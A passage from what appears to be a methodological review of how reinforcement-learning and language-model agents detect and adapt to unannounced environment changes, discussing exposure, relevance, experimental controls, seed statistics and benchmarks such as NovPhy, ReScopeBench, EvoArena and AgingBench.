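An agent cannot detect a hidden change in an object it never touches, however good its detector is. Exposure is how often an agent's own behavior brings it into contact with the change. Suppose an agent touches the changed object in a share e of tasks and recognises the change in a share d of those contacts. If the tasks are independent, its average delay is 1 ÷ (e × d) tasks, including the task in which it reports the change.

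| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with contact (e) | 20% | 90% |
| Contacts in which it recognises the change (d) | 90% | 30% |
| Average delay in tasks | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Average delay in contacts | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Agent B reports the change sooner because it encounters the change more often, even though its detector is only a third as likely to recognise the change on each contact. Measuring from the first contact, as in the tests that start timing when evidence first appears, removes part of this effect. Agent A may still go several tasks between contacts, so counting contacts instead of tasks removes the rest.

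Low exposure to a change also limits the percentage of trials in which an agent can detect it. An agent that touches the changed object in 2% of tasks has a 45% chance of never touching it in 40 tasks, so even a perfect detector could detect the change in only about 55% of trials.

An agent sometimes has to act to detect a change. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. After the change, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored, so it still sees "left" in 70% of first images. A test based on recorded starting images would find no change, but once the agent moves, its movements appear reversed.

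### Changes that help, harm or do nothing

Size and visibility do not determine whether a change matters for the task. According to Bercasio and colleagues, the change in a useful test should be relevant (it affects performance), noticeable (it leads to different observations) and controllable (it rewards some policies differently from others). A sideways force that no push can overcome is relevant but not controllable. Every agent fails, so the test cannot distinguish good agents from bad ones.

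Bercasio and colleagues run a baseline agent with and without each candidate change to find those that meet the first condition. In Monopoly, this agent normally won 69% of games. Of the 12 changes they report, ten lowered its number of wins, one of them by 99.9%, and two raised it, by up to 16%. (They label these figures absolute, but the figures must be relative, since a 69% win rate cannot fall by 99.9 percentage points.) They count a large effect in either direction as a success and may revise a candidate that has little effect.

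This selection makes a test more sensitive but also biases it. The chosen set contains few harmless changes, so it cannot show whether an agent overreacts to them. The selection also favors changes that the baseline agent handles badly. If an experimenter uses the same agent as the baseline in SAIL-ON's ratios, a new agent will look better than it would on changes chosen without reference to either agent.

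*NovelGym* uses "nuisance" as a label for irrelevant changes, whereas Boult and colleagues use it for cases where regret calculated with full knowledge of the world differs from regret calculated from what the agent can observe. For example, suppose an invisible second cart changes without affecting the first one. If the experimenter penalises the agent for failing to report the change, the agent has regret under the full-knowledge calculation but none under the one based on its observations. Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them in the metrics.

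Their framework also explains why a change in the world may not be a change for the agent. It distinguishes whether the world is new, whether the observations are new, and whether the agent registers anything as new. A new color is a change only for an agent whose observations include color. Conversely, a transmission fault can produce an image the agent has never seen even though the scene hasn't changed. If the agent reported that image as new, an evaluator would record a false alarm, as with the unfamiliar view through the open door.

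### What the color change shows about adaptation

NovPhy's DQN results show how a change's relevance affects measured adaptation. Each cell gives the average pass rate over the last half of the changed tasks. The gain is how much DQN Adapt's added component raises the pass rate above the frozen agent's.

| Change | Frozen DQN | DQN Adapt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New color | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
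| Magnetic wood | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Fan | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Stronger updraft | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Updraft becomes a downdraft | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Storm after the first bird | 0.27 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Inverted gravity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Slingshot on the other side | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DQN Adapt reached its highest final performance after the color change, but that change ranks only fifth by gain because the frozen agent already passed most of the tasks. Gamage and colleagues explain that the new color did not drastically affect what the agents had to do. The results for the fan and the magnetic wood are much better evidence that the added component works.

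The zeros at the bottom of the table are also hard to interpret as failures to learn. Gamage and colleagues point out that the agents kept using the supplied planning tool, even though inverting gravity or moving the slingshot made it useless. People, who aimed for themselves, ended with pass rates of 0.92 and 0.97.

The relevance of a change also affects whether detecting it helps. In the tasks that needed a single force, Gamage and colleagues found no significant difference in pass rates between players who noticed the stronger updraft and those who did not. Players only had to adjust the angle of the shot slightly, which they could do without realising that anything had changed. However, with only about a dozen players per combination, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

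When the updraft became a downdraft in the rolling tasks, however, players needed a considerably different shot, and those who missed the change did significantly worse. In five combinations of change and scenario, players who took longer to detect the change had lower final pass rates, with correlations between −0.6 and −0.7. These correlations do not show that slow detection caused the low pass rates, because a poor understanding of the game might cause both.

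### Is it a mistake to ignore an irrelevant change?

If the only aim is to perform the task, ignoring an irrelevant change is not a mistake. The pole-balancing agent kept its score under altered gravity without adjusting anything, and relearning could only have wasted time. Reports of harmless changes also take up the attention of the people who have to check them.

One reason to report harmless changes is that they can become harmful later. Suppose the cart's pushing force falls from 10 to 6. This alone may not affect the score. But if a sideways force of 8 then appears, the agent cannot keep the pole up, although it could have with the original pushing force. An operator who had known about the weaker push could have repaired the cart in time.

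The relevance of a change can reverse the ranking of two agents. In an invented example, an experimenter runs 60 trials with relevant changes and 40 with irrelevant ones, and neither agent raises an alarm before the change.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant changes reported | 54 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Irrelevant changes reported | 4 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Score if the agent should report every change | 58% | 81% |
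| Score if it should report only relevant changes | 90% | 49% |

Agent Y would be the better monitor for a maintenance team, while agent X would disrupt a system that stops work after every alarm less often. The first two rows are useful to both kinds of reader, but each combined score is useful to only one. An experimenter who wants a single score should choose the rule before seeing the results.

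### Designing trials that account for the change

One remedy is NovPhy's requirement that every solution deal with the change. Gamage and colleagues divide each solution into three phases: the immediate effect of the agent's action, the events that follow, and the interactions that complete the task. In their example of a bowling game, a slippery lane affects the middle phase because the ball has to roll along it. Every change in NovPhy affects at least one phase, so it is relevant to the task, but an agent is certain to encounter it only in successful attempts. An agent that keeps shooting in the wrong direction may never encounter the change.

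NovPhy's matching normal tasks help keep unrelated differences in difficulty from looking like a performance drop, but the match is not exact. Gamage and colleagues create the normal version by removing the change and then adjusting the layout until the task is solvable again, so the two versions can require different levels of precision. Training a new learner only on the changed tasks, as in transfer research, would show how difficult those tasks are on their own.

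Testing several sizes of the same change gives more information than testing one. Suppose one agent can balance the pole against sideways forces of up to 6 and another against forces of up to 3. Both agents succeed at a force of 2 and fail at a force of 8. Only forces between 3 and 6 separate them, and an experimenter cannot know that range in advance. Experimenters can also control visibility with the method of Pinto and colleagues, which can produce levels with a chosen detection difficulty while keeping the change itself the same.

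A simulator that already tracks each object can record every contact between the agent and the change with little extra work. Researchers can then tell whether an agent with a long delay met the change and failed to recognise it or spent most of the trial elsewhere.

Results are easier to interpret when researchers report them separately for each type of change. DQN Adapt's average final pass rate over NovPhy's eight changes is 0.44. Leaving out the two changes that the planning tool could not handle raises it to 0.58, and a test with only the new color, the fan and the magnetic wood would have given 0.76. The pass rate also varies with the physical scenario. Averaged over all eight changes, it was 0.59 when the agent had to roll an object and 0.11 when it had to apply several forces.

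## Comparing agents fairly: prior skill, stored data, budgets and controls

A comparison between two agents can be unfair even when both face the same change. One may have kept more old data, practised for longer beforehand, or had more attempts before the experimenter scored it. Any of these advantages can make it seem better at adapting.

### Old data in the replay buffer

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, compared DQN with Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search rather than designed by a person. Both played Catch on an 8×8 grid, moving a paddle to catch a falling ball. After 87,000 interactions, Luo reversed the controls, so the command for left moved the paddle right, and the agents kept learning for another 87,000. Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play, and the area is the average score after the switch.

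With DQN's original settings, Disco103's area was 0.516 higher than DQN's. When Luo cut DQN's replay buffer to the same capacity as Disco103's, DQN's area was 0.090 higher. When Luo instead kept the large buffer but emptied it at the switch, DQN's area was 0.315 higher.

A replay buffer stores past experience. Each entry records a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. DQN learns from small random batches of these entries, so it can use each experience many times. Once the buffer is full, new entries replace the oldest ones.

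After the controls are reversed, DQN keeps learning from old entries in which the left command moved the paddle left, which is now wrong. Its original buffer could hold 100,000 entries and contained about 87,000 when the controls changed. New entries therefore made up half of the buffer only after 50,000 more interactions, and 13% of the entries were still old when the run ended. The smaller buffer, which could hold 28,672 entries, was half new after about 14,300 interactions and entirely new after 28,672. DQN with this buffer took 31,200 interactions on average to reach a score of 0.8, so it recovered at about the time the last old entries were replaced.

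Luo also ran versions in which the reward moved and in which nothing changed:

| Agent | Reversed controls: area | Final score | Moved reward: area | Final score | No change: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 0.563 | 0.965 | 0.523 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DQN, 100,000 entries | 0.049 | 0.351 | 0.050 | 0.526 | 0.934 |
| DQN, 28,672 entries | 0.656 | 0.940 | 0.453 | 0.736 | 0.932 |
| DQN, emptied at the switch | 0.881 | 0.934 | 0.622 | 0.788 | 0.932 |

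When the reward moved, Disco103 still led DQN with the matched buffer by 0.070 in area, but it also led by about 0.06 when nothing changed. Moving the reward reduced Disco103's area by 0.471 and DQN's by 0.479, so nearly all of the remaining lead comes from Disco103 being better at ordinary Catch.

Emptying the buffer at the switch gives DQN an unfair advantage, because it requires knowing when the change happens. Disco103 did not have this advantage, and Luo did not test it with an emptied buffer. The difference of −0.315 therefore shows how much the old data had hurt DQN's performance, but not that DQN would beat Disco103 if neither used information about when the change happens.

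The matched comparison is fairer, but it equalizes only capacity. The two agents still update on different schedules. DQN's share of random actions had also fallen to 5% well before the switch, which may have slowed its search for the moved reward. Balloch avoided the buffer problem by using only PPO, which has no replay buffer, and named the timing of buffer resets as a possible confounder.

### Reaching a common level or the agent's own

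Luo uses two kinds of recovery target for different purposes. In a larger version of Catch that never changes, the target is 90% of an agent's own final score. PPO first reached its target after 245,500 interactions and A2C after 350,900, but PPO's target was only about 0.82, while A2C's was 0.87. Luo therefore reports the final scores next to the times.

Luo uses target scores of 0.8 and 0.9 for every agent after a change and counts interactions from the switch. Runs that never reach a target count as 87,000 interactions, and the tables list how many runs did reach it. When the reward moved, Disco103 reached 0.8 in all 18 runs, after 44,100 interactions on average. DQN with the emptied buffer reached it in 14 runs, with an average of 62,800. DQN still had the larger area because it improved sooner, although it levelled off at a lower score. Someone who needs a score of 0.8 would therefore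 choose Disco103, but DQN might be the choice if the main aim is to avoid a long period of failure.

The time an agent takes to reach its own final level also depends heavily on tuning. In the larger game, Disco103 needed 133,400 interactions with a learning rate of 0.01, but almost four times as many (500,200) with a rate of 0.0003, which took it to a slightly higher final level. A researcher who tries many settings for a new method and only one for its competitor could therefore produce a difference of this size even if the new method were no better.

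Interaction counts also leave out work done before the experiment. The search that produced Disco103 used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours. That computation matters when comparing ways to develop learning rules, though not to someone who downloads the finished rule.

### People and agents in NovPhy

An agent beat people under only one of NovPhy's eight changes, magnetic wood, where DQN Adapt scored 0.75 and people scored 0.69. The agent's score comes from the last 20 of its 40 changed tasks, while people's comes from the last two of their four. The agent had two further advantages: Gamage and colleagues told it when the change came, and it had trained on normal tasks from the same template, while people had at most four normal tasks in each trial.

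Comparing areas under the success curve doesn't correct for unequal practice, because the agent's area covers 40 tasks and the human area covers four. Gamage and colleagues could have given people more attempts. Their volunteers played about 65 tasks in 25 to 30 minutes, or roughly 25 seconds per task, so 40 changed tasks would take about 17 minutes. That is too long for every volunteer to repeat for all 40 combinations of change and scenario, but each could manage one or two combinations.

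Even without these problems, the agent's lead over people would be weak evidence, because it is only 0.06 and Gamage and colleagues report the agent's pass rate as 0.75 ± 0.16.

### Unequal skill before the change

In another of Luo's experiments, the agents played a small version of the Atari game Breakout. Luo reversed the controls halfway through 8,000 rounds of learning and also ran the same agents without the reversal for comparison.

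| Agent | Changed run: before → end | Unchanged run: before → end | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 9.80 → 8.76 | 8.85 → 12.30 | −4.49 |
| PPO | 5.12 → 5.32 | 5.03 → 5.84 | −0.60 |
| A2C | 5.03 → 5.22 | 4.88 → 5.69 | −0.62 |

If recovery means regaining the old score, PPO and A2C recovered and Disco103 did not. But Disco103 had a harder target because it had played better before the switch, and it still finished with by far the highest score.

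The unchanged runs separate the effect of the change from ordinary continued learning. The last column is calculated as

effect = (end − before, with the change) − (end − before, without it).

For Disco103, this gives (8.76 − 9.80) − (12.30 − 8.85) = −4.49. Its score fell by about 1 point after the controls were reversed, but would probably have risen by more than 3 without the reversal. PPO's score rose by 0.20 with the reversal and by 0.80 without it, so the reversal may have harmed PPO even though its score went up.

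A simpler calculation subtracts the final score without the change from the final score with it, which gives −3.54 for Disco103. The two answers differ because the two groups of runs had different scores before the switch (9.80 and 8.85). Comparing gains instead of final scores corrects for that difference, but it also adds the random variation in the earlier scores. By either calculation, Disco103 lost more points than the other agents. It also lost a larger share, finishing at 71% of its final score without the change, compared with 91% for PPO and 92% for A2C.

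Similarly, in Wibowo and colleagues' gridworld, PPO's success rate kept improving after its outputs became less precise, but it stayed below the rate in the run without the change. Comparing scores only before and after the change would have made the loss of precision look harmless or even helpful.

Their no-change run also shows how much DQN's success rate fell when the obstacles began to move, although it later returned almost to its old level. Over all 400 episodes, the success rate averaged 0.616 with moving obstacles and 0.687 without them. The first 250 episodes were identical in both conditions, so the whole gap comes from the last 150, when the success rate was lower by an average of 0.071 × 400 ÷ 150, or about 19 percentage points.

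### Too much practice before the change

An experimenter can introduce the change after every agent has had the same amount of training, or when each agent reaches the same score. The first method gives fast learners more practice after they have mastered the task. If one agent masters a task after 1 million steps, another after 4 million, and the change comes at 5 million, the faster agent has repeated its solution for 4 million steps and the slower one for only 1 million. The second method removes the difference in skill but gives the slower learner more training in total.

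Extra practice before a change can make recovery slower. Balloch argues that an agent that learns a model of its environment collects most of its data along the route it prefers. The longer it trains, the more closely its model may fit that route, and the less useful the model becomes when the route stops working. This is plausible, but Balloch did not test it by varying how long the agent trained before the change.

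Neural networks can also lose some of their ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard networks trained on long series of tasks eventually learned new ones no better than a shallow network. One possible cause is that units in the network stop responding to their inputs.

Luo found an extreme case of inactive units in full-size Atari Pong. None of the 30 runs improved by two points, and after a million interactions the network's first layer showed no activity on 18 test observations. If no unit in that layer responds to anything on the screen, the agent cannot tell one situation from another, and the usual learning signal cannot reach the layer to repair it. The rules of Pong never changed, so the runs are not evidence that long practice caused the failure. But if the rules had changed,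 a researcher could easily have mistaken the agent's failure to learn for a failure to adapt.

Slow recovery can come from misleading old knowledge or from a network that has become worse at learning anything. To separate these causes, researchers can train a fresh network to imitate the old agent's behavior from before the change, then give both networks the changed task. Both would start with nearly the same behavior, so if the fresh network recovered faster, the old one had probably lost some of its ability to learn.

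### What each control isolates

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The same agent with no change | How its score would have developed anyway |
| A frozen agent in the changed world | How well the old policy works before any new learning |
| A new agent trained only in the changed world | How hard the changed task is to learn without old knowledge |
| A random agent in the changed world | The score that luck alone earns |
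| The same agent, told of the change | How much having to detect the change costs |

Gamage and colleagues used several of these controls together in their tests with magnetic wood. The random agent passed 6% of the later tasks and the frozen DQN passed 10%, so the frozen agent did little better than chance. A DQN that continued learning passed 24%. Ordinary learning can therefore account for about 14 points of DQN Adapt's 65-point gain over the frozen agent, and the added component for the other 51. Because all the learning agents knew of the change, these results do not show how much worse they would have adapted if they had needed to detect it themselves.

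A no-change run can also show that an agent never learned the task. On a 16×16 grid, Luo tested a version of Disco103 without its extra prediction tasks. After the controls were reversed, its area was 0.036, compared with 0.415 for the full version. Its area was only 0.054 even without the reversal, so the low score is not evidence that it failed to adapt. On the smaller grid, where this version did learn the game, its area after the reversal was slightly larger than the full version's.

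A new agent is the best control for changes that make a task harder. For a simulated walking robot, Balloch shows the learning curves of new agents beside those of agents adapting to a different thigh length. The thighs lengthen from 0.175 to 0.3 meters in one set of runs and shorten by the same amount in the other. Testing both directions helps because slow recovery in only one may mean that one body is harder to control than the other.

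The names of experimental controls can be misleading. Luo's "frozen" version of Disco103 stops updating only the memory inside its learning rule, while the agent itself continues to learn. Its area after the game's controls were reversed was 0.553, almost the same as the full version's 0.563. This suggests that Disco103 did not need to update that memory to recover, but the comparison does not measure how well the old policy worked in the changed game.

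### How many runs are enough

Two runs of the same agent can end very differently because of chance. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's starting weights. If an experimenter uses n seeds for each of two agents, and the scores of both have a standard deviation s, the standard error of the average difference between them is

s × √(2 × (1 − ρ) ÷ n),

where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' scores on the same seed. With s = 0.2 and no correlation, the standard error is 0.13 for five seeds and 0.07 for 18. If the correlation is 0.8, five paired seeds bring it down to 0.06, which is slightly better than 18 unpaired ones.

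Pairing works best when the same agent runs with and without the change, because the two runs can be identical until the switch, as they were in Wibowo and colleagues' gridworld. In Luo's Breakout runs, the scores before the switch differed between the two conditions, so something other than the change must have varied too. Two different learning algorithms use their random numbers in different ways, so their scores may be only weakly correlated even when they share a seed.

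For the main Catch comparisons, Luo subtracts one agent's score from the other's for each of 18 seeds and averages the differences. Luo estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing 18 seeds at random, allowing repeats, recalculating the average, and doing this 10,000 times. The resulting interval contains most of the recalculated averages. For the matched buffer with reversed controls, it runs from −0.175 to −0.030, so DQN's lead is small but unlikely to be due to chance differences between seeds.

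These intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because Luo makes 11 main comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, at least one of 11 ordinary intervals would exclude zero about 43% of the time. Luo therefore uses a roughly 99.5% interval for each comparison, which keeps the overall chance of such an error near 5%.

Luo's averages also leave out the four highest and four lowest of the 18 values. This keeps a few unusual runs from having a large effect on the average, but it can hide failures. If 14 runs have an area of 0.6 and four have an area of 0, the ordinary average is 0.47, but the trimmed average is 0.6. Reports should therefore give the number of runs that recovered beside any trimmed average.

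Running more seeds cannot make up for testing too few changes. In 12 runs of Catch with mirrored observations, Disco103 had an area of 0.626 and A2C had 0.243. When Luo instead reversed which outcome earned reward, the order switched, with A2C at 0.897 and Disco103 at 0.709. The agents had almost equal scores before both changes, and the 95% intervals for their areas did not overlap in either experiment.

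## Language-model agents: task scores and updated knowledge

A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, such as functions for searching records or booking a seat. Its weights usually stay fixed while it works, so it adapts through text, using the tool results in its current context and the notes it saves for later tasks. An experimenter can read those notes after every task and compare what the agent wrote about the changed environment with what it did.

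### Eighteen applications that change without notice

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* introduced ReScopeBench, a benchmark of 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking, course registration and clinical records. The applications contain 352 tasks in total, in streams of 16, 24 or 32. The researchers make 26 unannounced changes, one to three per stream. In the cinema application, for example, they cancel some showings and open replacements before task 9, and before task 17 they change which checkout channels some pricing plans accept.

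Each change makes some of the agent's knowledge outdated but leaves related knowledge valid. The agent has to use its tools to discover this knowledge, which covers both structure, such as where a file belongs, and rules, such as which approval a payment needs. Its tool-use budget is too limited for it to look everything up again in each task.

Each of 20 models goes through every stream twice. In one run, it keeps its notes and can search records of earlier tasks. In the other, the experimenters clear the notes and records after every task. Every task starts a fresh conversation in both runs, so the second run resembles the new-agent control, which uses a new agent for each task. ReScopeBench has no counterpart to the frozen agent, which would keep its old notes but be unable to edit them, and no stream without changes.

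### Scoring the task and the notes

The benchmark's measure of performance just after a change uses the run with notes. If s(d) is the score on task d, from 0 to 100, and D is the set of tasks that come immediately after a change, then

drift-onset performance = (1 ÷ |D|) × sum of s(d) over the tasks in D.

The formula subtracts nothing, so the result is a score rather than a drop in performance. The score also includes anything the agent learns during the task.

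To score the notes, the researchers wrote a private list of claims about each application, such as the current location of a folder. After each task, GPT-6 Astra reads everything the agent has saved and marks each claim as correctly recorded or not. Let N be the claims that a change introduced or altered. Let V be the related claims that the agent had right just before the change and that are still true. Then

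update coverage = 100 × (number of claims in N that are correct after the first affected task) ÷ |N|

recovery timeliness = 100 × (L − τ + 1) ÷ L.

L is the number of tasks from the first affected one until the next change or the end of the stream. τ is the position within those L tasks of the first task after which every claim in N and V is correct at the same time. If that never happens, recovery timeliness is 0.

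Suppose an agent works through a stream of 16 tasks. Before task 9, the invoice folder moves and a new upload code replaces the old one. An approval rule and a size limit, which the agent had recorded correctly, stay the same.

| Notes after | New folder | New code | Approval rule | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 9 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Task 10 | Correct | Correct | Missing | Correct |
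| Task 11 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Update coverage is 50 because the agent recorded one of the two new facts after task 9. It recorded the second after task 10, but lost the approval rule when it rewrote the note. The four claims are first all correct after task 11, the third affected task, so τ = 3. With L = 8, recovery timeliness is 100 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75. If the agent had kept the approval rule, recovery timeliness would have been 87.5.

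The score also depends on L, the number of tasks after the change. The backup application changes before task 5 of 16, so L is 12, and the clinical application changes before task 11 of 16, so L is 6. An agent that completes its notes on the third affected task scores 83 in the backup application and 67 in the clinical one.

Like other combined measures, recovery timeliness can give the same score to different behavior. With L = 8, an agent that updates half of its notes immediately and never updates the rest averages 50, and so does an agent that updates all of them on the fifth task.

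### Slow first updates, better later ones

Keeping notes raised the average task score from 18.4 to 59.8 across the 20 models in the published table. On the first affected tasks, the average with notes was 35.6. The difference between 59.8 and 35.6 is only a rough measure of the drop, because the 59.8 also includes the opening tasks, when the agents had not yet learned anything.

| Model | Task score with notes | Drift-onset performance | Update coverage | Recovery timeliness |
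|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 81.12 | 50.37 | 37.63 | 78.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.50 | 42.11 | 29.37 | 74.12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.98 | 46.75 | 33.27 | 72.89 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.47 | 40.51 | 33.53 | 65.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.23 | 30.29 | 17.50 | 44.88 |

No model recorded more than 37.63% of the needed updates after the first affected task. Speed at the first task did not determine the later ranking. GPT-6 Astra ranked second of 20 models in recovery timeliness and tenth in update coverage, while Gemini-3.8-Flash ranked ninth in recovery timeliness and second in update coverage.

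Much of the shortfall in recovery timeliness comes from notes that never became complete. The researchers followed 2,340 combinations of a model, a change and a group of related claims, and 708 of them (30%) never reached the point where all the claims were correct together. These count as 0, whereas the earlier formula for unrecovered runs entered the length of the window. Since the models' average recovery timeliness was 55, the combinations that did reach that point must have averaged roughly 79. With L = 8, that means completing the notes on about the second or third affected task. (This is only approximate, because the published averages give each application equal weight.)

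About 10% of the 1,520 completed combinations that the researchers could follow for two more tasks became incomplete again. Recovery timeliness does not reflect these lapses because it records only the first success.

### Equal drops and unequal recoveries

To see how the type of change matters, the researchers subtract the score without notes from the score with notes on the same task and call the difference the performance advantage. This partly corrects for some tasks being harder than others, which a plain before-and-after comparison would not do.

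When a change moved or renamed resources, the advantage fell by 35.98 points from the task before the change to the first affected task. When a change altered which tools could complete an operation, it fell by 36.63 points. By the fourth affected task, the advantage was only 0.16 points below its pre-change level for moved or renamed resources, but still 8.69 points below it for tool changes.

This may be because an agent can look up a moved folder in one step but has to work out a new sequence of tools by trial and error. The evidence for a general difference is weak, because the benchmark contains four structural changes but only two tool changes, one in course registration and one in purchasing software, and each model went through each stream once per condition. The 8.69 points may reflect how hard those two applications are.

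Differences between tasks also make it hard to tell whether agents get better at adapting with practice. In the streams with three changes, the average score over the first four affected tasks rose from 68.62 after the first change to 70.50 after the second and 72.53 after the third. The tasks and the changes differed each time, and the researchers do not interpret the rise as faster adaptation.

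### Replacing old facts and keeping valid ones

Update coverage does not distinguish correcting a false note from learning something for the first time, because N is the same for every model whether or not it knew the old facts. To isolate revision, the researchers selected 487 cases in which the model had recorded every fact that was about to change and at least one related fact that would stay the same.

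| Affected task | Replacement facts recorded | Still-valid facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21.47% | 89.05% |
| Second | 43.07% | 88.07% |
| Third | 59.40% | 90.38% |
| Fourth | 64.63% | 91.07% |

The models seldom destroyed good notes while correcting bad ones. The main weakness was that more than a third of the replacement facts were still missing after four tasks.

Some of that delay, however, comes from the task schedule, because an agent can't record a folder's new location until a task leads it to look there. In the file-management application, the researchers checked when each model first read the replacement information, for 122 pairs of a model and a changed fact. After the first affected task, only 13 pairs had a correct note, but in 101 of the others, the model had not yet read the new information through the tool that lists it. Of the remaining 21 pairs, 13 (62%) had a correct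 note.

By the fourth affected task, nearly all the models had read the replacements. There were 92 correct notes, 12 facts that a model had read but never recorded correctly, and 14 that it had recorded correctly and then lost. The last two groups, 26 pairs in total, are failures of note-keeping. For example, Qwen3.8-Max wrote down new folder identifiers after task 8 but left them out after task 10. The pairs from the first task mostly reflect that the models had not yet seen the change.

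Update coverage also gives no credit for noticing a change before learning the new value. In one case, a folder's location changed before task 7. GPT-5.5 tried the old location during that task, received an error, and saved a warning that its stored location was out of date. Two tasks later, it looked up the new location and corrected the note. The judge scored the claim about the folder's location 0 after task 7 and 1 after task 9, although GPT-5.5 had recorded the change on the first affected task. Detection delay could be measured from such warnings, but ReScopeBench does not calculate it.

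### Correct notes, failed tasks and the reverse

An agent can complete a task while its notes are wrong, for instance by finding a moved folder but leaving the old path in memory. It can also fail with perfect notes. The researchers measured how often each happens in the file-management and clinical applications, where they could match every request to the knowledge it needed. Within the same tasks, they compared requests for which the agent already had complete notes with requests for which it did not.

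The models fulfilled 95.31% of requests when their notes were complete and 71.28% when they were incomplete. In raw numbers, 21 of 625 requests failed despite complete notes, and 458 of 679 succeeded despite incomplete ones. Complete notes were clearly associated with success, but a task score would be a poor substitute for reading the notes. Most of the 24-point gap came from requests that the models never submitted.

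In one clinical task, a model failed despite having the right knowledge. Four models had correctly recorded everything they needed to make four corrections. Each correction used 2 units of a 17-unit budget, and each look at a record used 5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 made all four corrections with 8 units. GPT-5.4 used 15 units checking three records, which left enough for only one correction. It had some reason to make one check, since its notes included a warning that one of the records had been inactive, and a single check would have left enough units for all four corrections.

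Agents' tool calls can show outdated habits even when the agents save no notes. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave models three interchangeable groups of scheduling tools, only one of which worked at any time, and silently changed which one. When the working group was one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 sent 25% of its calls to it and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite sent 23%. But GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns and Gemini completed 39%, because GPT-5.5 usually tried the working group along with the broken ones, while Gemini often did not try it.

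Both figures should be compared with the control, in which the same group of tools worked throughout. GPT-5.5 sent only 52% of its calls to that group in the control, so much of its scattered calling was a general tendency rather than a failure to detect the change. Adding an instruction to reuse tools that had just worked and switch after a failure raised its score for staying on the working tools from 0.14 to 0.86.

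### How far to trust a judge of notes

The researchers had GPT-6 Astra judge whether each model's notes were correct, including its own, but withheld the models' names. They repeated all the judgments with GPT-6.1 Sol, which agreed with Astra on 98.79% of structural claims and 99.24% of rule claims, so random misreading is unlikely to explain the main results. However, both judges come from OpenAI and used the same scoring instructions, so they could share mistakes. The researchers describe the agreement as consistency, not proof of accuracy.

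The judge also checks the agent's notes only for the claims on the list. A note that contradicts a listed claim loses credit, but a false note about something else doesn't lower the score. An agent that saves a lot of text may therefore score well even if some of it is wrong.

### EvoArena: versions of the same task

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains sequences in which one setting changes from version to version. Its three parts are 441 command-line tasks in chains of four or five versions, 50 chains of updates to real software projects, and 505 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences shift over long conversations.

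The benchmark reports step accuracy (the share of individual tasks solved) and chain accuracy. In the command-line and preference parts, a chain counts only if the agent solves every step. In the software part, chain accuracy is the share of steps solved before the first failure, so chain accuracies from different parts are not comparable.

In the command-line part, GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of tasks but only 31.8% of chains. Xu and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that agents struggle to stay reliable as environments evolve, but a gap would appear even if nothing changed. An agent that solved 62.8% of unrelated tasks would solve every task in only about 10% of random groups of five (0.628⁵ ≈ 0.098). GPT-5.5's 31.8% is much higher, probably because versions of an easy task are all fairly easy. Showing how much the changes lowered its score would require chains of unchanged tasks of similar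 difficulty.

The command-line tasks also give the agent instructions for the current version, so they test whether it follows new requirements more than whether it notices an unannounced change. In the software part, the experimenters install the official solution after each step instead of the agent's own, so a failed update can't affect the next one. This makes each step a fairer test but removes a difficulty that agents would face in practice.

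For the preference questions, Xu and colleagues also checked whether the agent's memory contained the evidence needed for each answer. Memory contained all of it for 72.5% of questions, but the agent answered 40.5% correctly, where guessing would give 25%. If both figures cover the same questions, the agent answered at least 32% of them wrong despite having all the evidence in memory. Adding EvoMem, a history of what each memory update replaced and why, raised the share of questions with complete evidence to 74.9% and the share answered correctly to 42.5%. Both gains are small, and the gap between the two shares stayed at about 32 percentage points.

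### AgingBench: outdated answers and where they come from

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, study what happens to an agent's memory over 50 sessions of conversation. Their benchmark, AgingBench, includes facts that users revise, such as a budget. The new value appears in the conversation, so the agent doesn't have to discover it. The main measure of revision is

stale rate = number of revised facts answered with a superseded value ÷ number of revised facts.

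Fixed rules compare each answer with the correct value, so the results do not depend on a language model's judgment. The table gives the stale rate after 50 sessions for four ways of organizing memory, each with an older and a newer model. It also gives the percentage of facts that had disappeared from memory, measured on a separate set of unrevised facts.

| Memory system | Stale rate: GPT-4o-mini | Stale rate: GPT-6 Luna | Facts missing: GPT-4o-mini | Facts missing: GPT-6 Luna |
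|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, searched for each question | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Notes the model manages itself | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Notes the model repeatedly consolidates | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The newer model helped greatly when it wrote the notes itself, but hardly at all when a search decided which old passages it saw. A stale rate needs a second measure beside it because forgetting can lower the rate: an agent gives no outdated answer about a fact it has forgotten altogether. In the last row, consolidated notes rarely produced outdated answers, but they had lost almost all the unrevised facts.

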